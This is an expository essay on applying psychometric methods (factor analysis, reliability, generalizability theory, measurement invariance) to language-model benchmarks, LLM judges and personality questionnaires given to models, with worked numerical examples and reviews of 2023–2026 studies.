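When tests of supposedly different abilities all correlate, one ability may lie behind them. Factor analysis, which works backwards from correlations to loadings, tests whether that would fit the data. Suppose that across many models, mathematics scores correlate with coding at 0.72 and with science at 0.63, and coding correlates with science at 0.56. If a single ability explains all three correlations, each is the product of two loadings. The square of the loading for mathematics is then

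0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

so its loading is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for science. The average of the squared loadings is 0.65, which means that the common factor accounts for 65% of the variation in the three tests.

Three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings, so they can't test the theory. Adding history as a fourth subject makes a test possible. If history correlates with mathematics at 0.45, its loading must be 0.5, and it should correlate with science at 0.35. If the actual correlation with science is 0.60, the two subjects share something else, perhaps factual recall, and the analysis needs a second factor. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often run the same calculation on random numbers and keep only the factors that are larger than chance would produce. Many studies replace factor analysis with principal component analysis,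 a closely related method that finds the weighted sum of scores with the most variation but doesn't set aside the error in each test.

Tests can share a large common factor even if no general ability exists. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews a dispute over human intelligence that began in 1904, when Spearman explained the correlations between mental tests by a single general ability, g. Thomson replied in 1916 that tests would also correlate if they drew on overlapping sets of skills. If each test draws on a random 60 of 100 small, unrelated skills, any two tests will share about 36 skills and correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. With five such tests, the first principal component would account for (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 68%, of the variation, even though the example contains no general ability. In human data the figure is typically 40 to 60%. Other theorists hold that abilities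 become correlated because they help each other develop. On both views, g summarizes the scores and has no causal role.

### Do language models have a general ability?

Factor analyses of language models usually find a first factor even larger than the one found in human test scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explains 75% of the variation, with every benchmark loading above 0.76. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the first factor explains almost 70%, though a comparison with random data allows up to three factors. *AGC-Bench* (2026) reports a creativity factor across 83 models that explains 81.5% of the variation in six domains, and 76.8% after adjusting for fluid reasoning. The adjustment rules out fluid reasoning as the explanation,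 but creativity scores could still rise and fall together because some models are larger and newer than others.

Across 19 models and five benchmarks, Krakauer found that the first component explained 90% of the variation. It still explained 77% after Krakauer subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, so steady progress over time accounts for only part of the pattern. Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialize. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for four models from September 2024 on. Krakauer acknowledges that this is too few models to confirm a second factor.

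His other evidence for specialization is that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks turn negative once the first component is removed, with an average of −0.24. This is largely an artifact of removing the component. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in it, so each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero, and a high score on one benchmark requires low ones elsewhere. Under that constraint, the average correlation among five benchmarks is about −0.25 regardless of the models. The pairs that stay positive, such as competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.59) and school arithmetic with coding (0.53), are more informative.

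### IntelliBench and the confound with compute

Sühr and colleagues use a hypothetical benchmark, IntelliBench, to show that a correlation between tests may prove little. Its builders write multiple-choice questions that even human experts find hard, and claim that the questions measure general intelligence in language models. As evidence, they report that models that do well on other benchmarks also do well on IntelliBench. But if the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, this agreement counts against the claim. All the benchmarks might instead reflect pre-training compute, the amount of calculation used in a model's initial training, which depends on the model's size and the amount of training data.

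Suppose that IntelliBench and an older test each correlate at 0.8 with the logarithm of compute. Even if they had nothing else in common, they would correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the observed correlation is 0.80, the correlation that remains after an adjustment for compute is

(0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.44

The builders could reasonably take the 0.44 as a sign that the tests share something besides compute. The part of the correlation that disappears after adjusting for compute may also reflect ability. Children's vocabulary and arithmetic both improve with age, so comparing only children of the same age would hide much of what they had learned. Developers likewise spend more on compute to make models more capable. If they succeed, adjusting for compute removes some of the ability that the test is supposed to measure, though correlations among finished models cannot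 show how much.

### Separating size from capability

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, built a statistical model around this problem. An ordinary factor model explains benchmark scores by capabilities and error, and ignores model size. Researchers who study scaling laws, the regular improvement of performance with size, have the opposite habit. One of their methods, observational scaling laws, summarizes benchmark scores by principal components and uses these to predict other scores, but leaves no room for error that is peculiar to one benchmark. Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches:

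capability = weight × log(model size) + remainder

task score = loadings × capabilities + task-specific error

Size can therefore affect a score only through a capability, and two models of the same size can differ in capability. A badly worded task affects only its own error term. Kearns also rescaled the scores, because multiple-choice results start at the level of guessing and flatten out near 100%. After rescaling, an improvement from 95% to 99% on a two-option task is almost as large as one from 75% to 95%.

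Kearns used data on 4,395 models from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on Hugging Face. The 19 tasks came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that ranges from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, or 0.48 after adjusting for model size. In an ordinary factor model of the raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. In the structured model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets these three as simple counting and parsing, semantic intuition, and multi-step reasoning, and concludes that the general factor in earlier studies was a stand-in for model size.

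I don't think the results support that conclusion. Kearns also fitted a model with the rescaled scores and no information about size, and its three main factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. So the rescaling broke up the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. The three factors in the structured model are also about as closely related to size as the dominant factor was. Adding size improved two indices that weigh fit against complexity, but slightly worsened the measures of fit alone. Kearns measured size by the number of parameters, which leaves out the amount of training data, so some of the remaining correlation of 0.48 may still come from compute.

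Kearns then used the structured model to predict language models' scores on each of 19 tasks from their capabilities, as estimated from the other 18. The relationship between capabilities and scores was fitted on the weakest 80% of the language models and tested on the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The structured model did better than observational scaling laws on 12 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of the advantage came from a single task. Both methods clearly beat size alone, which is good evidence that the capability estimates reflect more than size. However, all 19 tasks were multiple-choice, so some of what carries over between tasks may be skill with that format.

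### Safety scores and small samples

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer choosing a model for an agent could use one safety benchmark in place of another. They ran up to 22 models on four such benchmarks. The three with broad coverage, R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, ranked the same 18 models differently. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in its material, and AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

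How closely a safety score tracked capability depended on how it was calculated. In R-Judge, the share of safe records that a model recognized correlated at only 0.16 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.71 when the score also gave credit for recognizing unsafe records. AgentHarm can favour weak models because it counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, ranked safest of the 18 models on this measure, but the score alone doesn't distinguish refusals from failed attempts.

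The best evidence that tests agreed came from AgentHarm and a separate test of whether models comply with disguised forbidden requests. Safety scores on the two correlated at 0.72 across 19 models, after adjusting for two knowledge tests. The two should agree, since both measure compliance with harmful requests. However, both also used OpenAI models as graders, and a shared method can raise a correlation. Replacing AgentHarm's grader with a Google model lowered the correlation only to 0.67, so the shared grader is less likely to be the explanation.

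Early in their study, Wang and colleagues seemed to have found a trade-off among seven models, in which those better at recognizing safe records in R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval for the first figure runs from −0.94 to 0.22, so seven models were too few to establish a trade-off. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The interval for all 18 models is still wide, from about −0.45 to 0.48.

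These intervals are too narrow if the models are related, because the formula treats each model as independent evidence. Models from one developer often share training data and methods. If a developer's models happen to be both careful and knowledgeable, adding five more of them will strengthen the correlation without showing that the two properties go together elsewhere. Wang and colleagues therefore also resampled whole developers, eight in all, and got an interval of 0.17 to 0.97 around the correlation of 0.72. Large samples can have the same weakness. Sühr and colleagues note that many of the roughly 4,500 models on the leaderboard Kearns used are versions of a few pre-trained ones. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from an earlier version of that leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones.

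## Reliability and the sources of measurement error

Scores on two tests of the same property can correlate weakly because both contain a lot of random error. The expected correlation between the scores is the correlation between the true scores multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If two honesty tests measured exactly the same thing but each had a reliability of 0.5, their scores would correlate at only 0.5. Researchers therefore need to know the reliability of both tests before concluding from a low correlation that they measure different properties.

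### How far off a score may be

Reliability, the true scores' share of the total variance, doesn't show how many points a particular score may be off, so testers also report the standard error of measurement (SEM):

SEM = SD × √(1 − reliability)

The standard error of measurement (SEM) is SD × √(1 − reliability), where SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores. Suppose the scores of a varied group of models on a safety benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.84. The SEM is 10 × √0.16, or 4 points, and the 95% interval around a score of 70 runs from about 62 to 78. The difference between two models' scores includes the measurement error of both, so its standard error is 4 × √2, or 5.7 points. A gap of less than about 11 points could be due to chance.

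Reliability also depends on which models are tested. In this example the total variance is 100, with 84 from true scores and 16 from error, so reliability is 0.84. A buyer who considers only the best few models might be comparing a group whose true scores have a variance of only 16. Psychometricians call this smaller spread range restriction. With the same error variance, reliability falls to 16/32, or 0.50. The SEM is still 4 points, so it is more useful than reliability for choosing between two particular models.

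Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this effect on benchmarks that rely on LLM judges. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations). On questions from MT-Bench, a widely used set of open-ended tasks, differences between systems accounted for 4.5% of the variance in scores, compared with 2.8% among ten current frontier models. On a set of questions that Anand had chosen because they separated models well, this share fell from 16.6% to 1.9%. A benchmark's reliability across several years of models is therefore a poor guide to how well it can rank the best current models.

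### Items, repeated runs and judges

Nobody can repeat a measurement endlessly, so psychologists estimate reliability from a few observations. They can check whether a test's items vary together (internal consistency), whether people get similar scores when they retake it (test-retest reliability), or whether different raters give the same scores (inter-rater reliability).

The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For a test with K items,

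α = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total scores)

If the items are scored right or wrong, the variance of each is p(1 − p), where p is the share of test-takers who get it right, and the coefficient is called KR-20. Ten benchmark questions that half of all models answer correctly each have a variance of 0.25, for a sum of 2.5. If success on one question is unrelated to success on another, the total scores also have a variance of 2.5, and KR-20 is zero. If models that get one question right tend to get the others right too, the total scores vary more. A variance of 10 would give a KR-20 of 0.83.

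Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *On the Use, the Misuse, and the Very Limited Usefulness*, explain that alpha is a lower bound on reliability and does not indicate how many properties a test's items measure. People often mistake a high alpha for evidence that a test measures only one. Sijtsma and Pfadt imagine adding up a person's shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. The sum would be about the same on every occasion, so its reliability would be close to 1, but alpha would be close to zero because the three are unrelated. Alpha can also be high for a mixture of properties if the test is long enough. *Assessing behavioral and psychological symptoms of dementia*, a review of clinical scales, cites a calculation for a scale that covers three independent properties with weakly correlated items. Alpha is 0.28 with six items and 0.64 with 18. The same calculation gives 0.97 for 300 items, an ordinary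 length for an AI benchmark.

Test-retest reliability is easier to study in language models than in people. A model doesn't remember the previous session unless the tester supplies it, so testers don't need to wait four weeks between tests. But perfect agreement between runs may mean very little. At a temperature of zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words, a model may repeat the same mistakes in every run. The software between tester and model can also produce false agreement by returning stored replies. When Anand first asked the judges to score the same answers again, 99.8% of the replies were stored copies of the earlier ones. If Anand hadn't noticed, the judges would have appeared perfectly consistent. When a model is updated, a change in its score may reflect a change in the model rather than measurement error. Testers should therefore treat a new version as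 a new subject, or as a new instrument if the model is the judge.

When LLM judges replace human raters, testers can check whether a judge agrees with itself and with other judges. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts from the benchmark Arena-Hard. Three runs with the same answers and instructions, at a temperature of zero, gave overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. But between any two runs, an average of 21.2% of the prompts changed outcome (a win for either model or a tie). The overall score hardly moved because these changes largely cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose outcome changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other. Most changes were on close calls. A rerun changed 43% of ties but only about 5% of the clearest verdicts.

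Different judges agreed with each other less than two runs of the same judge did. Yorke measured agreement beyond chance with a weighted kappa, which was 0.76 between runs of GPT-4.1 and between 0.44 and 0.55 for pairs of different judges. A developer could reasonably use GPT-4.1 to compare two models overall, but should hesitate to flag an individual answer as unsafe based on a single verdict. Greater repeatability isn't always an improvement, because a judge can become more consistent while distinguishing between fewer answers. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning, reruns changed only 5.6% of outcomes, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%.

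Judge models differ considerably in how often their verdicts change between runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs of models in which one should beat the other, for example because it was a newer generation. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 12 of the 15 pairs as expected in every run. Only eight pairs came out as expected under every judge, so rerunning Gemini alone would not have shown that the other four results depended on the choice of judge.

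### Separating the sources of error

An alpha coefficient and a retest correlation each reflect one source of error. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963, estimates several sources together and uses those estimates to predict how reliable a different measurement design would be.

Testers first decide what they want to tell apart, such as models, and which conditions of measurement, called facets, could have been different. If the facets are prompts and runs, every model is run at least twice with every prompt so that the testers can split the variance in scores into components. They want to measure the variance between models. The model-by-prompt component is large if different models do better with different wordings. The residual covers the differences between runs and anything else the design leaves unexplained.

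With four prompts and two runs per prompt, testers might find a variance of 30 between runs of the same model under the same prompt. This is the residual variance, and averaging the two runs halves it to 15. After the testers subtract the general effect of each model and each prompt, these averages still have a variance of 35. The residual accounts for 15 of this, so the model-by-prompt component is 20. The models' overall averages have a variance of 58.75. The model-by-prompt component contributes 20/4 = 5 because there are four prompts, and the residual contributes 30/8 = 3.75 because there are eight runs, which leaves 50 for real differences between models.

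To predict the reliability of another design, the testers divide each error component by the number of conditions over which they would average it:

reliability = 50 / (50 + 20/prompts + 30/(prompts × runs per prompt))

| Design | Answers per model and task | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 1 run | 1 | 50/(50 + 20 + 30) | 0.50 |
| 1 prompt, 10 runs | 10 | 50/(50 + 20 + 3) | 0.68 |
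| 5 prompts, 1 run each | 5 | 50/(50 + 4 + 6) | 0.83 |
| 10 prompts, 1 run each | 10 | 50/(50 + 2 + 3) | 0.91 |

Running one prompt ten times gives a less reliable result than running five prompts once each, even though it takes twice as many runs. More runs of the one prompt cannot raise reliability above 50/70, or 0.71, because every run contains the same model-by-prompt error.

These figures apply when scores are used to rank models. Some prompts may also be harder than others for every model, which doesn't affect the ranking but does affect whether a model reaches a fixed score. If these differences add a variance of 10, the figure for one prompt and one run falls from 0.50 to 50/110, or 0.45. Psychometricians call the figure for rankings the generalizability coefficient and the figure for absolute scores the dependability coefficient.

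In a tutorial titled *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) works through a fuller example in which three language models grade 120 written requests by learners of English, with four versions of the instructions and five runs of each combination. Kishore simulated the data, so the results illustrate the method but can't show how real models behave. The variance splits as follows.

| Source of variance | Share |
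|---|---|
| Differences between the learners' texts | 67.5% |
| Some models grade more harshly | 4.8% |
| Some prompts lead to harsher grades | 3.3% |
| Models rank the texts differently | 9.5% |
| Prompts rank the texts differently | 3.2% |
| Effect of a prompt on harshness depends on the model | 0.5% |
| Effect of a prompt on the ranking depends on the model | 4.5% |
| Runs and unexplained error | 6.7% |

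Repeated runs in Kishore's study agree closely, with a median agreement of 0.93. This figure overstates the reliability of the grades because a model's idiosyncratic opinion of a text stays the same from run to run and is counted as part of the text's true score. When Kishore treats models and prompts as sources of error, the generalizability coefficient for a single grade is 0.74. Five runs raise it to 0.78, while four grades from two models with two prompts each raise it to 0.88 at a lower cost. The variance estimates are uncertain when a study has few models. With only three models, Kishore estimates the variance in harshness between models at 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1.

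In real evaluations, the facet that matters most varies with the instrument. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges decide whether 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, were safe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall result, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. Prompt wording contributed less than 0.5% by itself, but differences in how the judges reacted to it added 12.4%. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A far larger design with eight repeats would cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only about another 5%. MMLU is multiple-choice and needs no judge. The choice of questions accounts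 for about 80% of the uncertainty there, so extra budget is best spent on more questions.

Adding questions to a benchmark with a single judge raises its reliability only up to a limit, because a judge that overrates one system's answers will probably overrate them on the new questions too. Anand calculates this limit for each benchmark, assuming one judge and unlimited questions. For MT-Bench, it was 0.60 with a judge drawn from the full panel of nine, which included an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and 0.80 with a judge drawn from the six current models. With 30 questions, it would take five of the current judges to reach a reliability of 0.8. Any report of a benchmark's reliability therefore has to specify which judges it covers.

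Anand raised the limit to 0.99 by asking judges which of two answers was better instead of asking for a score from 0 to 5. This part of the study included only 11 systems, but the lower end of the 95% interval was still 0.93. But the change brought back some judges' position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers using such comparisons need to present each pair in both orders.

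### Why KR-20 cannot isolate a judge's errors

Checking a judge against gold labels (labels that testers take as correct) usually means paying people to produce them. KR-20 requires only the judge's verdicts, but it doesn't measure whether they are correct. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) assembled 210 short answers to science questions from prepared sentences, and so knew exactly which of ten checklist claims each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was present. On the 180 answers for which its output was usable, 4.72% of its verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a team that took 0.52 as the reliability of its judge would have given the same low score to a judge that made no mistakes.

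The KR-20 of 0.52 depends only on how the claims were spread across the answers, and the formula has no term for the judge. The average answer contained 5.5 of the ten claims, so each claim was present in roughly 55% of answers and had a variance of 0.55 × 0.45. The ten variances add up to about 2.5. The correct totals had a standard deviation of 2.16, so their variance was 4.67. KR-20 is then 10/9 × (1 − 2.5/4.67), or about 0.52.

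Range restriction also lowers reliability coefficients such as KR-20. Zhu simulated a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72% and varied only the answers. When every answer had the same chance of containing each claim, KR-20 averaged 0.01. When that chance ranged from 10% for some answers to 90% for others, it averaged 0.68. A team could thus raise the coefficient without making its judge more accurate by adding some very good and very bad answers to the test set. A less accurate judge can also get about the same coefficient as a more accurate one. KR-20 was 0.45 for a judge with 10% errors on a moderately varied set, and 0.46 for a judge with 20% errors on a more varied one.

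In terms of generalizability theory, the design has answers and claims as facets but only one judge with one prompt, so the judge's errors are counted in the other variance components. Scattered errors count as noise and lower KR-20, while repeated leniency towards the same answer counts as a real difference between answers and can raise it. In Zhu's data, scattered errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to 0.47 on average, but the judge's actual errors clustered, which raised it to 0.52. The nearly exact match with the coefficient from the correct verdicts was therefore partly luck, but the simulation doesn't depend on that match.

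Zhu found the same kind of problem in two statistics for pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of five claims, the judge made the correct decision for 92.8% of the answers. The dependability index for that pass mark was only 0.60 for the judge and 0.54 for the error-free verdicts, but the index compares squared distances from the pass mark and doesn't estimate the share of correct decisions. The Livingston-Lewis method does estimate that share, and gave 0.81 for the judge and 0.78 for the error-free verdicts. It treats the ten claims as a sample from a longer list and counts the variation from sampling them as error. This is useful to an examiner who writes new questions every year, but it doesn't measure the judge's accuracy.

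Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge is wrong in each direction, compared with gold labels. Here the judge was too lenient, accepting 10.4% of the claims that were absent and rejecting 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five. A tester also needs the two error rates to correct a count of cases for the judge's mistakes. If a team reports KR-20 at all, it should also report the value for the gold labels and the spread of the answers.

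A team without gold labels can still vary the wording of the judge's instructions and estimate how much the scores change. This works even for a judge that gives identical scores in every run and so has a retest reliability of 1.00. The estimate needs more than a few wordings. In Zhu's simulation of such a judge, the dependability coefficient averaged 0.87, but single studies with three wordings mostly produced values from 0.67 to 0.99. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) varies the prompt by adding typing errors or line breaks and by paraphrasing it, but treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to be a judge. Zhu objects to this cutoff. The objection seems right, because the same model could pass on a set of very different texts and fail on a set of similar ones.

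### Repeatable scores that are wrong

Even a well-designed reliability study does not show whether the scores are correct. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) compared three models as graders. DeepSeek's scores were the most repeatable, but GPT's corresponded best to the official labels.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, studied this on a larger scale and registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve language models graded 977 Brazilian students' practice essays for the national school-leaving exam, each at least three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Nine of the models reached a dependability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two. By this standard they were good graders, but they differed widely in strictness. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher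 than the human graders did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower.

The usual check, correlation with human scores, would not have revealed how much the models differed in harshness. Subtracting 189 points from every essay's score leaves a correlation unchanged, and all 12 models correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and errors in them probably explain part of why the correlations were low. Those errors can't explain the 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient models, since both graded the same essays. In a second collection of essays, in English, two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale on average, while the harshest and most lenient models differed by 15% to 33%.

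Essays and their topics accounted for 60% of the variance in the Brazilian scores, differences between models in overall strictness for 17%, disagreements between models about particular essays for 14%, and repeated runs for 8%. One run of a randomly chosen model therefore has a dependability of 0.60. Three runs of the same model would raise it only to 0.63, while one run each of three models would raise it to 0.82. Sunkavalli's figure of 0.80 for single models is higher because it counts only differences between runs as error.

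A school could instead use a set of human-graded essays to measure how strict its model is, and adjust the scores. Sunkavalli tried this with 100 essays, and the typical error fell from 191 to 160 points. At a pass mark of 600, one of the strictest models, Amazon's Nova Lite, had wrongly failed 56% of all essays. After the adjustment it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. The school would also have to repeat the adjustment whenever the developer updated the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than version 4.5 did, and a school that switched could have mistaken the drop for a sharp decline in its students' writing.

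Averaging over several models removes only the errors that differ between them. Any error they share counts as true-score variance in a generalizability study. Kishore built such an error into artificial data by making all three models reward long texts. The average of their grades still correlated at 0.88 with the human grades and met the usual standards for agreement. The bias appeared only when Kishore checked whether the difference between the models' and humans' grades grew with text length.

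Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found shared errors in real ratings. They had 16 language models rate seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of mathematics lessons in American primary schools. The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with those of trained observers. Hardy and Kim also compared the ratings with how much each teacher's pupils had learned, adjusting for the pupils' earlier results. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the variation in error, so a better choice of either would have left most of it. Using only the ratings on which the models were unanimous worsened the match with pupils' learning. Learning gains are a noisy measure of teaching, which limits how closely any rating could match them, but noise alone would not make the models agree with each other more than with the observers.

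## Whether a test built for people measures the same thing in AI systems

Researchers often give language models questionnaires and exams written for people. Repeating such a test shows how stable a model's score is, but not whether the score means what it would mean for a person. A model that averages 4.2 out of 5 on a conscientiousness questionnaire, well above the human average, may be more conscientious than most people, or it may agree with any statement. Comparing the model with people requires measurement invariance, which holds if people and models with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers.

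### What has to be equal

The usual definition, which Sühr and colleagues take from a 1993 paper by the psychometrician William Meredith, is that a test X is invariant if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every level y of the trait ξ and every group g, where F is the distribution of answers. Someone who already knows a respondent's trait level learns nothing more about the answers from knowing the group.

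Researchers compare item intercepts and loadings between people and AI systems. In factor analysis, an item's score is its intercept, or baseline, plus its loading times the trait, plus error. Suppose that for people the conscientiousness item "I plan ahead" has an intercept of 3.4 and a loading of 0.6, with the trait measured in standard deviations from the human average. An average person then scores 3.4, and a person one standard deviation above average scores 4.0. If the intercept for language models is 4.0, a language model at the human average will score the same as a person one standard deviation above it. If the loading for language models is only 0.2, two models that differ by one standard deviation in the trait will differ by 0.2 points, a third of the difference between two such people.

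Psychologists distinguish weaker and stronger forms of invariance, depending on how much of the item model is the same in both groups.

| Form | What is equal in both groups | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which trait | Saying that the test has the same rough structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Comparing how the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Comparing the groups' averages |
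| Strict | Also the error variances | Comparing the spread of scores as well |

The standard way to check whether a test measures the same thing in different groups is a multi-group confirmatory factor analysis. Researchers first check that the expected structure fits each group separately. They then force the loadings to be equal across groups, see whether the fit becomes significantly worse, and do the same with the intercepts and error variances. One common measure of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI), should be at least 0.95.

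Another method looks for differential item functioning, which means that an item is harder for one group than for another at the same overall level. For example, a question works differently for people and models if, among those that answered 30 of the test's other 39 questions correctly, 80% of the people but only 45% of the models get it right. The method relies on most of the other questions working the same way for both groups, because otherwise equal totals don't indicate equal ability.

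### The argument against human tests

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. They argue that the builders of a personality test choose and weight its items according to how a sample of people answered, so a score has meaning only against that pattern of answers. Language models do not belong to the population the sample came from. This would not matter if their answers followed the same pattern, but they don't. Sühr and colleagues conclude that a model's score lacks the meaning it would have for a person.

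Test scores can differ even when the test measures nothing of interest. Sühr and colleagues give the example of sixth-graders sitting a university mathematics exam, whose marks might depend on who could discreetly look up answers on a phone. They also show that an item can be more weakly related to a trait in a language model than in people. In a human sample, "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so the trait explained 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6%.

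A model can also get an average score close to the human one without having anything like the trait. Personality questionnaires usually contain reverse-keyed items, for which agreement counts against the trait. Suppose a model strongly agrees with both "I am outgoing" and "I am quiet". The first answer scores 5 for extraversion and the second, once reversed, scores 1, so the average is 3. Human averages on this questionnaire run from 2.89 to 3.66, depending on the trait. Repeating any other answer would also produce a 3, and random answers would come close, so a score near the human average is very weak evidence of a human-like personality.

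### Treating one model as a population

The first evidence that models answer differently from people came from small studies of OpenAI and Meta models. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared three models with 1,015,342 people on a 50-item questionnaire. It measured each respondent's tendency to agree by how much higher they scored on ordinary items than on reverse-keyed ones. The average difference was close to zero for people, 0.6 points for GPT-4, and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's tendency to agree was stronger than that of 89% of people.

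The same researchers then had each model answer a different questionnaire as 100 fictional characters. People's answers sort fairly cleanly into the "Big Five" traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness, but no model's answers did. A structure with three sub-traits per trait had a CFI of 0.90 for people and between 0.39 and 0.61 for the models. Cronbach's alpha still reached 0.94 for Llama 2, which a tester could easily have mistaken for a sign of a good test. When the researchers fitted a simpler structure, with one factor per trait, the CFI was about the same for GPT-4 (0.78) as for people (0.79), so GPT-4's answers differed from people's mainly in their finer structure. The fit was too poor for a formal test of invariance.

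Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, gave two questionnaires to 365 British adults and about 400 times to each of three GPT models. One covered six broad traits, including honesty-humility, and the other dark traits such as sadistic cruelty. GPT-4 Turbo gave identical answers to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark-traits questionnaire, the other two models' answers to different items were too weakly related to contain any factor. On the six-trait questionnaire, the expected structure fitted the human answers only moderately (CFI 0.75), while the GPT-3.5 analysis produced impossible correlations above 1 and the GPT-4 analysis never reached a solution. In an exploratory factor analysis, the first factor for both models consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items, whatever trait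 they were supposed to measure.

A check based only on total scores would have missed these problems in GPT-4. GPT-4's honesty-humility scores correlated negatively with all four dark traits, as they do in people, though less strongly in most cases. In GPT-3.5 the correlations were about +0.4, so runs that scored higher on honesty-humility also tended to score higher on the dark traits.

Neither study is conclusive, because each treated a single model as a population. If one person filled in a questionnaire 400 times, the differences between the copies would come from changes in mood and mistakes. A factor analysis of those copies might not recover the traits on which people differ. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that honesty and the dark traits should still correlate as they do in people. That reply is weak, because the correlation across people doesn't determine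 how one person's answers vary from day to day.

### Treating each model as an individual

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, avoided this difficulty by counting each of 56 models as one respondent. They compared the models with 20,993 people on a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, in which between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. If A is a respondent's average answer to the ordinary items and R the average answer to the reverse-keyed ones before any reversal, then on a scale from 1 to 5

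trait = 3 + (A − R)/2

bias = (A + R)/2 − 3

A respondent with averages of 4 and 2 has a trait score of 4 and no bias. The model that strongly agrees that it is both outgoing and quiet has averages of 5 and 5, which gives a trait score of 3 and a bias of 2.

If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the ordinary items will agree less with the reverse-keyed ones. For neuroticism, the correlation between average agreement with the ordinary items and with the reverse-keyed items was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models. The share of the differences that comes from bias towards agreeing or disagreeing is (1 + correlation)/2, or 9% for people and 84% for models. Across all five traits, it was 9% to 16% in people and 81% to 90% in models. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so a general eagerness to please users cannot explain the pattern.

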